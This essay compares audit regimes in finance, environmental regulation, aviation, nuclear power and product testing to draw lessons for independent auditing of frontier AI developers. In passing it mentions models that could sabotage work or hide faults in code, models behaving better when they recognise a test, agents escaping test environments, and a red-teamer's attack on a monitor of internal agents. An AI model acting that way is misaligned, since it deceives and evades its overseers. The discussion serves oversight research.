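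Andersen employees shredded Enron documents that autumn as regulators began to ask questions. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury badly, but by then little of the firm was left. Enron's fees had been only about half a percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. A firm can therefore look financially independent of a client even when the people who handle that client depend on it financially.

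### Wirecard and EY

The German payments company Wirecard was worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018. In June 2020 it disclosed that €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist, and soon became insolvent. Its auditor, EY, had given it clean opinions for almost a decade. Half of Wirecard's revenue and all its profit supposedly came from partners who processed payments in Asia. Wirecard's administrator later found that this business had probably never existed, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*.

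Wirecard claimed that a trustee was holding its cash from Asia in accounts at OCBC, a Singapore bank. From 2016 to 2018, its auditor, EY, accepted documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee without checking with OCBC, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. An auditor at another firm called independent confirmation of bank balances "equivalent to day-one training at audit school". OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had such an account there, according to Fortune (2020).

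EY has said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws obliged it to rely on the trustee. That might explain why EY had no letter from the bank, but not why it signed the audit without one.

EY also came close to finding the fraud. In early 2016 it asked the trustee to confirm the balances. Wirecard's managers rushed to find an explanation for his written reply, and he then confirmed that he held the cash (The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023)). In March 2017 EY warned Wirecard twice in writing that it had too little proof of revenue from 2015 and 2016, and threatened to qualify its opinion, but it issued a clean opinion on 5 April, according to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*.

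Martin Wambach, a special investigator for the German parliament, later led a team that reviewed 90 gigabytes of EY's data, including 40,000 emails. He found that EY had missed signs of fraud and had relied on executives' spoken assurances on key questions. EY had checked the Asian revenue only through confirmations from the partners and the trustee. EY maintains that Wirecard deceived it and that its auditors worked professionally and in good faith.

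Enron's auditor had helped with transactions that it then had to judge. Wirecard's auditor failed mainly by accepting evidence from people who could have faked it. An AI auditor would repeat Wirecard's auditor's mistake if it accepted a screenshot of access logs from the developer instead of extracting the logs from the system.

The penalties were small beside the losses. Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) fined EY €500,000 and five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. It also banned the firm for two years from taking on new audits of "public-interest entities", which include listed companies. *German watchdog finds EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (The Irish Times, 2024) reports that the regulator did not establish criminal intent, and that without it German law would cap EY's liability in a civil case at €4 million. That cap is about 0.2% of the missing cash. If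 it applied in the worked example above, the expected penalty for leniency would be €200,000, compared with €20 million in lost profit for being strict.

Wirecard's administrator is still seeking €1.5 billion from EY, and in December 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ordered the firm to open most of the files he requested. In October 2026 the same court ruled that a model case brought for investors was inadmissible. *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reported that their lawyers plan to resume the individual lawsuits. Liability that takes more than six years to settle has little influence on an auditor deciding now whether to sign.

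### The Sarbanes-Oxley reforms

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron and other accounting scandals. American accountants had mostly supervised one another until then. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the firms that audit public companies, inspects their work and disciplines them. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Public companies pay for most of the PCAOB's budget through a compulsory fee based on their market value, so it does not have to win clients.

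The Act also bars audit firms from selling certain services to the companies they audit, such as designing financial systems or acting as the internal auditor. According to a textbook on Pressbooks, the lead and reviewing partners must leave a client after five years. A firm also cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm during the previous year.

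Each listed company must have an audit committee of independent directors, who appoint the auditor, set the fee and approve in advance any other work the auditor does for the company. This makes it harder for a finance chief to dismiss an auditor who asks awkward questions. But the directors still serve the audited company, which also pays the auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, supported making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress only ordered a study of the idea.

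### Whether audits improved

The PCAOB publishes how often its inspectors find that an auditor signed without enough evidence. For the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the share of inspected audits with this fault rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*). In 2025 it was 8%. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were at 34% and 33% (Flook 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*). Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they inspected (Bloomberg Tax 2026, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*).

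A fault of this kind does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the rates probably overstate how common poor audits are. Even so, after two decades of inspection, some auditors still do not routinely gather adequate evidence.

The sudden improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret because the SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and staff and replaced all but one of its board members. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, writes that the Big Four's rate would have been about 17% if the trend since 2022 had continued. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% over three inspection rounds, and Kramer puts the odds that chance alone explains the latest drop at 1 in 6,000.

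Kramer admits he is speculating, but he suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed, which the law would allow them to do in private. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, but this year's were dated from 21 May to 22 July, with EY's last. The board's new chairman and his chief of staff both used to work at EY. Better audits may explain part of the fall, but the rate depends on both the auditors and the inspectors, so outsiders cannot tell which of them changed.

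Comparisons between companies give better evidence that inspection works. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not, and found that the first group was more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls. In 2020, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Neither study can fully separate the effect of inspection from other influences on companies, but both provide evidence of a real benefit.

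### What the public expects and what auditors promise

An auditor who gives a clean opinion promises only "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no important errors, whether from fraud or mistake. A badly run company can get a clean opinion if its accounts truthfully record its losses. Many people take a clean opinion to mean that a company is honest and sound. Accountants call the difference between that belief and what the auditor promises the "expectation gap".

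Some of what people call an expectation gap is poor auditing. EY appealed to the gap when it said of Wirecard that "even the most robust audit procedures may not uncover this kind of fraud", as City AM's *EY ‘failed to request Wirecard bank statements for three years’* reported. Forgers can sometimes fool a careful auditor, but the judge in the trial of Wirecard's former boss said that EY could have acted differently and exposed the matter more than a year earlier.

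The gap could be wider in AI, because readers may take a clean compliance audit as proof that a model is safe. The financial idea of an acceptable error also doesn't apply well to AI. A financial auditor can ignore a €1 million mistake in a company with profits of €1 billion, but one exposed copy of a model's weights could matter more than a thousand well-protected copies.

### The Gujarat experiment

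Sarbanes-Oxley restricted the model in which companies pay their own auditors, but did not replace it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a replacement in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 a court order had required heavily polluting plants there to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed scientific qualifications, had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements.

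The researchers worked with the regulator and took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They put 233 plants into a treatment group at random and left 240 under the old system as a control group. The experiment ran for two years and changed four things for the treatment group:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
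- Engineers from independent colleges measured pollution again for a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at a sample of control plants. The comparison below covers eight air and water pollutants.

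| | Plant hires and pays | Assigned auditor, central pay and rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit when engineers checked | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. For soot and dust, auditors in the control group reported 73% of readings just under the limit, low enough to comply without looking suspicious. The engineers' checks found only 19% in that range. In the treatment group, auditors reported 39% of readings there and the engineers found 14%, so some cheating continued.

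Some audit firms worked in both the treatment and control groups at once, and they reported more pollution at plants in the treatment group. The reform therefore probably did not succeed merely by attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own pollution readings at the plants. On average, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, mostly because of cleaner water. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants probably cleaned up because an honest report was most likely to bring them a penalty. The regulator ordered or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

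The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. Because they tested the changes as a package, they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not assigned it at random. They also warn that auditors and the engineers who rechecked their work might learn to collude over a longer period.

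### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors were qualified, certified, subject to time limits and at risk of losing their licences, but they still misreported on a large scale. An AI audit regime that copied those safeguards but let developers choose and pay their auditors could fail in the same way. The experiment also suggests that a better auditor changes a company's behaviour mainly when someone acts on the report.

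Other features carry over less well. An engineer can measure the same chimney again ten days later and compare the readings, but two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Paying AI auditors for accuracy would be unwise where nobody knows the right answer, because they might report what they expect the second team to say. A Gujarat auditor could also learn a plant in a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where clients take time to understand, as in finance, and that applies at least as much to a frontier developer.

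The largest difference is the number of participants. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, while frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialist non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. An auditor with Tarn as one of its four clients could lose a quarter of its income if Tarn left, and Andersen could not stand up to a client that brought in only half a percent.

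An AI assessor that refuses a developer's money still isn't fully independent, because it needs the developer to give it access to the next model. A company can punish a critical report by inviting a different assessor next time, and everyone in a small field will notice. Brundage and colleagues describe this as an implicit pressure to avoid unwelcome findings. Paid work is also growing. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) noted in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were bringing in external evaluators, and asked whether auditors paid by the labs can stay independent.

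### Changing who pays and who chooses

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to direct payment by the audited company, including an industry levy, a regulator-run fund, and payment by insurers or large customers. They recommend more research before choosing one. A levy looks the most practical, since a similar one already funds the PCAOB. If five developers with revenue of $10 billion each paid 0.05%, the levy would raise $25 million a year. That would cover a $1 million audit of each company and leave $20 million for harder audits and for training new auditors. Insurers have a stronger interest in accurate audits than the audited company does, but mostly on matters that affect the losses they cover.

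Paying auditors from a common fund does little if the developer still chooses who receives the money, because auditors would still compete to please developers. Who chooses the auditor matters at least as much as who pays. An independent body could keep a list of qualified auditors, remove any with a conflict of interest, and draw one at random for a fixed term of perhaps three to five years. Tarn could object that an auditor's biologist used to work for its main rival, but it could not name the replacement or end the contract early. The body would also have to set standard terms of access, or Tarn could obstruct an auditor it disliked without dismissing it.

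Random assignment could match a developer with an auditor that lacks the right skills, and this may happen often because there are so few auditors. The assigning body could instead appoint a team from several organisations, for instance one that knows biology and one that knows computer security. The body would also need protection from developers' lobbying, since a company that cannot choose its auditor may try to influence the choice.

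### Cooling-off periods, accreditation and an auditor of auditors

An auditor who hopes to get a job at Tarn has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and audit organisations in either direction. In such a small field, these would sideline people who have trained frontier models, who are often the best at examining them. A rule that stopped former Tarn staff from auditing Tarn for two years, but let them audit other developers, would keep most of their expertise in use.

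Accreditation addresses auditors' competence. Brundage and colleagues propose tiers of certification with endorsements for particular specialities, so a firm could qualify to audit data security without expertise in biological risk. The FRONTIER Act would put the same idea into law by licensing independent verification organisations. A certificate alone is weak protection, as Gujarat showed, and the threat to withdraw it is less credible if no other firm could take over the work. Regulators have had this problem in finance since Andersen's collapse reduced the number of large international audit firms from five to four, and they would find it very hard to close another.

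For this reason, the supply of auditors affects their honesty as well as the number of audits. Requiring high-level audits of every developer at once would either create a queue or encourage new firms to sell quick, shallow reports. It seems safer to start with the most advanced developers while paying to train more auditors. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND, Transluce and five other organisations founded in December 2025, could help by agreeing on common standards, but it is a voluntary group of assessors and cannot discipline its members as the PCAOB can.

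Brundage and colleagues therefore also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. PCAOB inspectors mainly read an auditor's files to check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence. An AI version should sometimes repeat the auditor's work as well, as the engineers did in Gujarat. It could rerun a random fifth of the tests and extract the access logs again, although this would not settle every matter of judgement.

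It could also plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector notices. At Tarn, a few senior people could agree to leave an unauthorised account on a test server. An auditor who missed it might have been unlucky, but one who missed five such faults in a row would need to explain why.

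The PCAOB's compulsory income has not protected it in recent years, because the SEC approves its budget and appoints its board. An AI overseer would be harder to weaken quietly if its board members served staggered terms, former employees of an audit firm could not vote on matters involving that firm, and it had to publish any finding the board removed from an inspector's draft, with the reason. Some of those findings would contain secrets, but the overseer could at least publish how many it had removed.

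### Private and government auditors

A government could avoid the payment problem by doing the audits itself. Its staff would not need to please a client, a law could give them access, and they could use classified information about who is trying to steal model weights. The UK AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, is already larger than any of the specialist non-profits. Brundage and colleagues say it also publishes more about its methods and findings than other government bodies.

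Government auditors also have conflicts of interest. A government may want its own country's developers to beat foreign ones, and it may be among their largest customers. New political leaders can replace an agency's managers or cut its staff, as happened at the PCAOB. Governments also struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and the American institute, CAISI, has far fewer resources than the British one. A developer could wait months for an agency with too few experts and would have no other auditor to use.

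Private auditors can hire faster and try different methods, and one organisation's blind spot need not affect every audit. Brundage and colleagues favour a private market partly to avoid depending on the state for all the expertise. Their argument is persuasive only if developers don't control that market. A reasonable division of the work would have private teams do most audits, with a public body assigning the teams, paying them from a levy and checking their work. Government specialists would handle the parts that need classified knowledge.

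Neither government agencies nor private firms solve the problem of trust between countries. China would have little reason to believe an American agency's report on an American developer, and might not trust a private American firm's report much more. Data and export laws in both countries can also keep foreign auditors out. An audit meant for rival governments would probably need inspectors from both countries, or from a third country that both trust.

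## What safety inspection in aviation, nuclear power and product testing shows

Financial auditors mostly check records of past events. An AI auditor must also judge whether a system is likely to hurt people, which is closer to inspecting aircraft, reactors and electrical goods. In American aviation, a government agency is in charge but lets manufacturers' engineers do much of the checking. American nuclear utilities inspect one another, and a regulator also oversees them. Makers of electrical goods pay a private laboratory to test their products.

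### How aviation certifies aircraft and learns from near misses

Airlines in the United States cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets federal safety rules. The manufacturer gives the FAA its calculations and test results, and government pilots take part in test flights. The manufacturer needs the certificate to sell the aircraft to US airlines. The FAA can also ground an aircraft already in service.

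A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It cannot punish anyone or change a rule, but federal law requires the Department of Transportation to answer its recommendations within 90 days, even if the department rejects them.

Aviation also has a system for reporting accidents that almost happened. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction to approach the airport. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier and had told their own airline, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Since 1976 the space agency NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics, removed the names and circulated the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. NASA has no power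 over anyone's licence, so pilots have less to fear from being honest with it.

Airlines and manufacturers accept this scrutiny because people who are afraid of crashes don't fly. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied other dangerous industries after the 2010 spill, reported that only 20% of Americans were willing to fly in the 1950s, when there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year. By 1991 airlines made at least ten times as many flights and had four or five major accidents a year, so the risk per flight had fallen to about a thirtieth of its 1950s level or less.

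### How delegation failed in the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. In 2011 the Deepwater Horizon commission called such delegation "a good example of industry and government 'sharing' experts". By then Boeing had moved to a looser version, in which it selected and managed the employees who approved work for the FAA. Before that, the FAA had appointed them and they had reported to the agency.

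Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The fullest official account is the *Final Committee Report*, which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published in September 2020 after an 18-month investigation.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically in certain conditions. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

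Boeing's representatives of the FAA knew about several of the dangers:

- In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond in four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 a representative agreed not to present MCAS as a new function, because Boeing feared extra costs, certification work and pilot training.
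- In 2016 a representative asked inside Boeing what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or the sensor failed. Boeing did not deal with the concern properly, and the representative did not pass it on to the FAA.

The committee acknowledged that not all such omissions broke FAA rules. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

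More government inspectors would not have fully solved the problem. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for instance on lightning protection for the 787. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 49% of respondents expected that nobody would address safety concerns.

One crew also failed to pass on a warning. The day before the first crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to MCAS. The captain logged the warning lights but not the use of the switches, so the next crew didn't know that the switches had saved the flight.

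Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the rules. In a statement quoted in AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, the FAA said its processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", though it also welcomed the scrutiny. If Boeing and the FAA were right about the rules, the MAX would have passed a compliance audit but failed an adequacy audit. According to Brundage and colleagues, a law Congress passed in 2020 limited manufacturers' certification of their own safety-critical systems and gave whistleblowers more protection.

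Boeing's representatives had better access than any AI auditor has today, but that access did little good because their careers depended on Boeing. Dario Amodei's proposal to give outside teams "employee-like access" would avoid this problem only if the teams' pay, promotion and instructions came from outside the AI company, and if they could report findings directly to someone with the power to act on them.

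### Nuclear power: inspection by other utilities

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to police its own standards as well as follow strict federal ones. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit they fund according to how many reactors they own.

The Deepwater Horizon commission described how INPO worked in 2011, when it inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were engineers from other utilities who joined for one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two writing and reviewing its report. It watched operators handle simulated emergencies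 and examined maintenance, training and safety culture. INPO discouraged checklists because a plant could meet every item on one and still be badly run.

INPO grades each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5, and a 5 triggers a shutdown. At an annual conference, INPO's president takes the utilities' chief executives into a private room and reveals every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 must explain the grade to the others on the spot. Later, at dinner, INPO announces only the plants that earned a 1. About 40% of plants earned a 1, and no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

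The grades are otherwise confidential, and members try to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). This secrecy partly answers the lawyers' objection that a frank report will become evidence against the company. It also keeps the public from learning what the inspectors found.

A plant must state in writing how it will fix each problem, and the next team checks whether the fixes worked. If a utility resists, INPO's chief executive approaches the utility's chief executive and then its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which would make insurance hard to get. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges less for plants with good grades. It also requires any utility that leaves INPO to show that it has equivalent oversight, which none had tried to do by 2011.

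The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, has the legal power to close a plant. At Peach Bottom, a dangerous plant in Pennsylvania, pressure from other utilities changed the management only after the NRC had used that power. INPO began reporting serious problems there in December 1984. Some employees were asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it shut in 1987. INPO then condemned the owner's plan for reopening so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

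### Whether INPO made reactors safer

According to INPO's figures, the typical American nuclear plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, most plants had no such shutdowns, and workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book about INPO, described the success of self-regulation as surprising.

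These figures don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC became stricter in the same years, and utilities had a strong commercial reason to keep plants running. There was also no group of similar plants without INPO for comparison. INPO's Jeff Place gives utility teams "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has sometimes found the inspections too lenient and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

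INPO can also miss serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. INPO had by then been inspecting plants for two decades. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, has since said that self-regulation is neither perfect nor sufficient.

Companies that share a reputation may also help one another hide faults. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle before more came out, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC and admires INPO, so he had no obvious reason to include a story that counts against it.

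### How a voluntary mark became a condition of sale

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began with funding from insurers, who had to pay for fires. The Chicago World's Fair of 1893 had about 160,000 electric bulbs, and few people could judge whether the new equipment was safe. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected it, then opened a laboratory with $350 of equipment and money from two fire insurers' organisations, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. His first test, in March 1894, checked a manufacturer's claim that its asbestos paper was noncombustible (*Underwriters Laboratories Inc*).

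Today a manufacturer pays UL to test samples against a published standard, for example by overloading a circuit and measuring how hot it gets. If the product passes, the manufacturer may put UL's mark on it. Inspectors then visit the factory without warning to check that it still makes the product that UL tested. A manufacturer that has changed the design can lose the mark.

No general federal law requires the UL mark on household appliances, but other rules made it hard for manufacturers to do without it. American cities and states adopted the National Electrical Code, first published in 1897, into their building laws, and local inspectors came to rely on the mark when approving equipment. Many large shops would not stock products without it. Federal workplace rules later required a recognised laboratory's approval for many kinds of electrical equipment, and since 1988 UL's competitors have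 been able to qualify too. Brundage and colleagues conclude from the history of product testing that commercial incentives can persuade many companies to take part, but that a legal requirement has often been needed to bring in the rest.

UL takes money from the companies it tests, as Andersen and the Gujarat auditors did. It has less reason than they did to be lenient, because it has thousands of clients and another laboratory can repeat a test and get the same answer. Clients can still cheat. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric, a circuit breaker manufacturer, announced that Federal Pacific had obtained many of its UL approvals by deception.

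### What carries over to AI

AI companies resemble nuclear utilities in that one company's accident can hurt them all. The White House accord of September 2026, for example, covers six companies, although the agents that had broken into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. Trout argues that this shared risk does not by itself make companies careful. Suppose a precaution costs one company 30 and saves it and four equal rivals an expected 20 each. The company does better to skip the precaution, and so do the others, even though the total saving would be 100. An inspection body can help all five by requiring each of them to take the precaution.

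Outsiders also find both nuclear power and AI hard to judge, and expertise is expensive. INPO matches the industry's salaries, and its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $1.5 million per site. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has $15 million a year, according to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026).

INPO's use of engineers from other companies would be much harder to copy. Most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so a visiting engineer learned little that could help his employer take the host's customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn a great deal that could help OpenAI compete. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* raised the same difficulty when the Deepwater Horizon commission suggested a similar body for oil companies, and added that meetings of rival executives could break antitrust law. An AI version would need its own permanent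 inspectors. It should also publish more than INPO does unless a regulator with the NRC's powers backs it.

A deeper problem is that AI lacks settled engineering standards. UL can state how hot a wire may get, and the FAA can compare the ten seconds a pilot took to respond with the four seconds its guidance assumes. There is no comparable agreed limit on how much an AI model may help someone trying to make a weapon.

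Accident statistics for AI are scarce too. By the calculation used for Tarn's chatbot, ten million flights without a fatal crash rule out a rate above about three in ten million, but 100 AI model releases without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about three in 100. Nuclear power also has few disasters, so INPO tracks warning signs such as emergency shutdowns. AI auditors could similarly count the times an agent left its test environment or a monitor missed a dangerous action. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals for reporting near misses in AI. A confidential system like NASA's would suit these reports, since employees may otherwise not come forward.

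AI also changes faster than reactors or aircraft. A developer may replace its best model several times between two INPO-style inspections. Sexton, who wants mandatory vetting before release, acknowledges that some government agencies take years to act while AI companies release models every few months. He cites cars as a precedent for vetting, but American carmakers certify their own cars, and the regulator tests samples afterwards.

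The 737 MAX shows how a company can exploit gradual change. It was the twelfth variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and Boeing saved money by describing MCAS as part of an existing system. If minor updates to an AI model get lighter audits, developers will have the same incentive to call a new model a minor update, so the auditor should decide which changes are minor.

Finally, unlike bad weather or worn parts, people who misuse AI search for the one condition that an engineer forgot to test. Airports can keep attackers away from aircraft, whereas an AI company has to let strangers use its product. Some models may also recognise a test and behave better during it, which an aircraft can't do. A certificate for an AI model should therefore cover less and expire sooner than one for an aircraft.

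Following up on bad findings may be the easiest practice to copy, because it doesn't require a mature science of AI testing. A safety board's recommendation gets an answer within 90 days, and INPO's next team checks what the plant has fixed. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in transport, energy, food, drugs and finance. It recommends formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and fix the problems, and for evaluators to check the result.

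### Whether oversight has to wait for a disaster

Many safety regimes began after people died or nearly did. The US Navy set up its submarine safety programme within 54 days of losing the USS *Thresher* and 129 people in 1963, and has not lost a submarine certified under it. The chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme after the 1984 leak in Bhopal, India.

Even a disaster in another country may not prompt an industry to act. After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, Britain made offshore oil companies demonstrate that they were managing their risks. The American oil industry's trade association resisted a similar rule for years, and the US government announced one only in September 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Shared costs did not prompt nuclear utilities to act early either. Trout points out that in 1975 Congress made them jointly responsible for losses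 from large accidents, but they would pay only after an accident, and they did not found an inspection body until an accident had happened.

The best counter-example is the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which American aviation leaders backed for commercial reasons. The Act put the federal government in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents before the United States had a large airline industry. No single airline disaster prompted it, but flying was already visibly dangerous, and the industry was losing potential customers as a result. Later reforms followed disasters, as safety reforms usually do. In 1958, Congress created the agency that became the FAA, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people.

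UL also began without a single decisive catastrophe, because insurers were already paying for ordinary fires. Early oversight seems most likely when safety failures are already costing somebody money. Everyday AI failures already give insurers and business customers a financial reason to demand checks, but governments would have to press for checks against catastrophes. Trout wants them to do so by requiring insurance that covers only catastrophic risks, a rule that could also bring business to his employer.

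Waiting for an accident before writing rules also tends to produce rules aimed at that kind of accident. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, Congress and the oil companies made tankers safer but did too little about the new risks of drilling in deep water. Rules written in response to the AI break-ins of 2026 could likewise make test environments secure but fail to address the risks of stolen model weights or biological weapons.

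## What outside reviews of AI companies have found, and how the companies responded

Since 2025, outsiders have reviewed parts of the safety work at several frontier developers. METR did most of these reviews. The developers took part voluntarily and set many of the terms, and no review covered a whole company. The reviews were therefore closer to trial runs than to the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose.

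### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work of their own accord. A model that did so would be misaligned, meaning it pursued aims its developer did not intend. Inside an AI company, such a model might weaken safety research or hide faults in code. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

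METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. Anthropic had given METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other unpublished evidence, which was more access than METR had received for any previous evaluation. METR examined the argument and the evidence in detail, and both the report and the review were revised before publication. Anthropic published METR's review together with one by two of its own staff.

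The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic argued that the conclusion would also apply to later models within certain limits. This means a developer doesn't have to start again with every release, but somebody has to check that each new model is within those limits.

Two later reviews show more clearly how Anthropic responded. METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated 11 February, then reviewed a revised version it received on 3 March, and published both reviews with an account of the differences. In another report, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic proposed changes, and in May METR published its original review with an updated one.

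These exchanges improved Anthropic's documents, but that did not necessarily make its models safer. A company can fix a weak argument by rewriting it, or it may discover that the argument is weak because a safeguard is missing. One METR employee tested a safeguard directly, spending three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had fixed by August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

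### OpenAI's open-weight model

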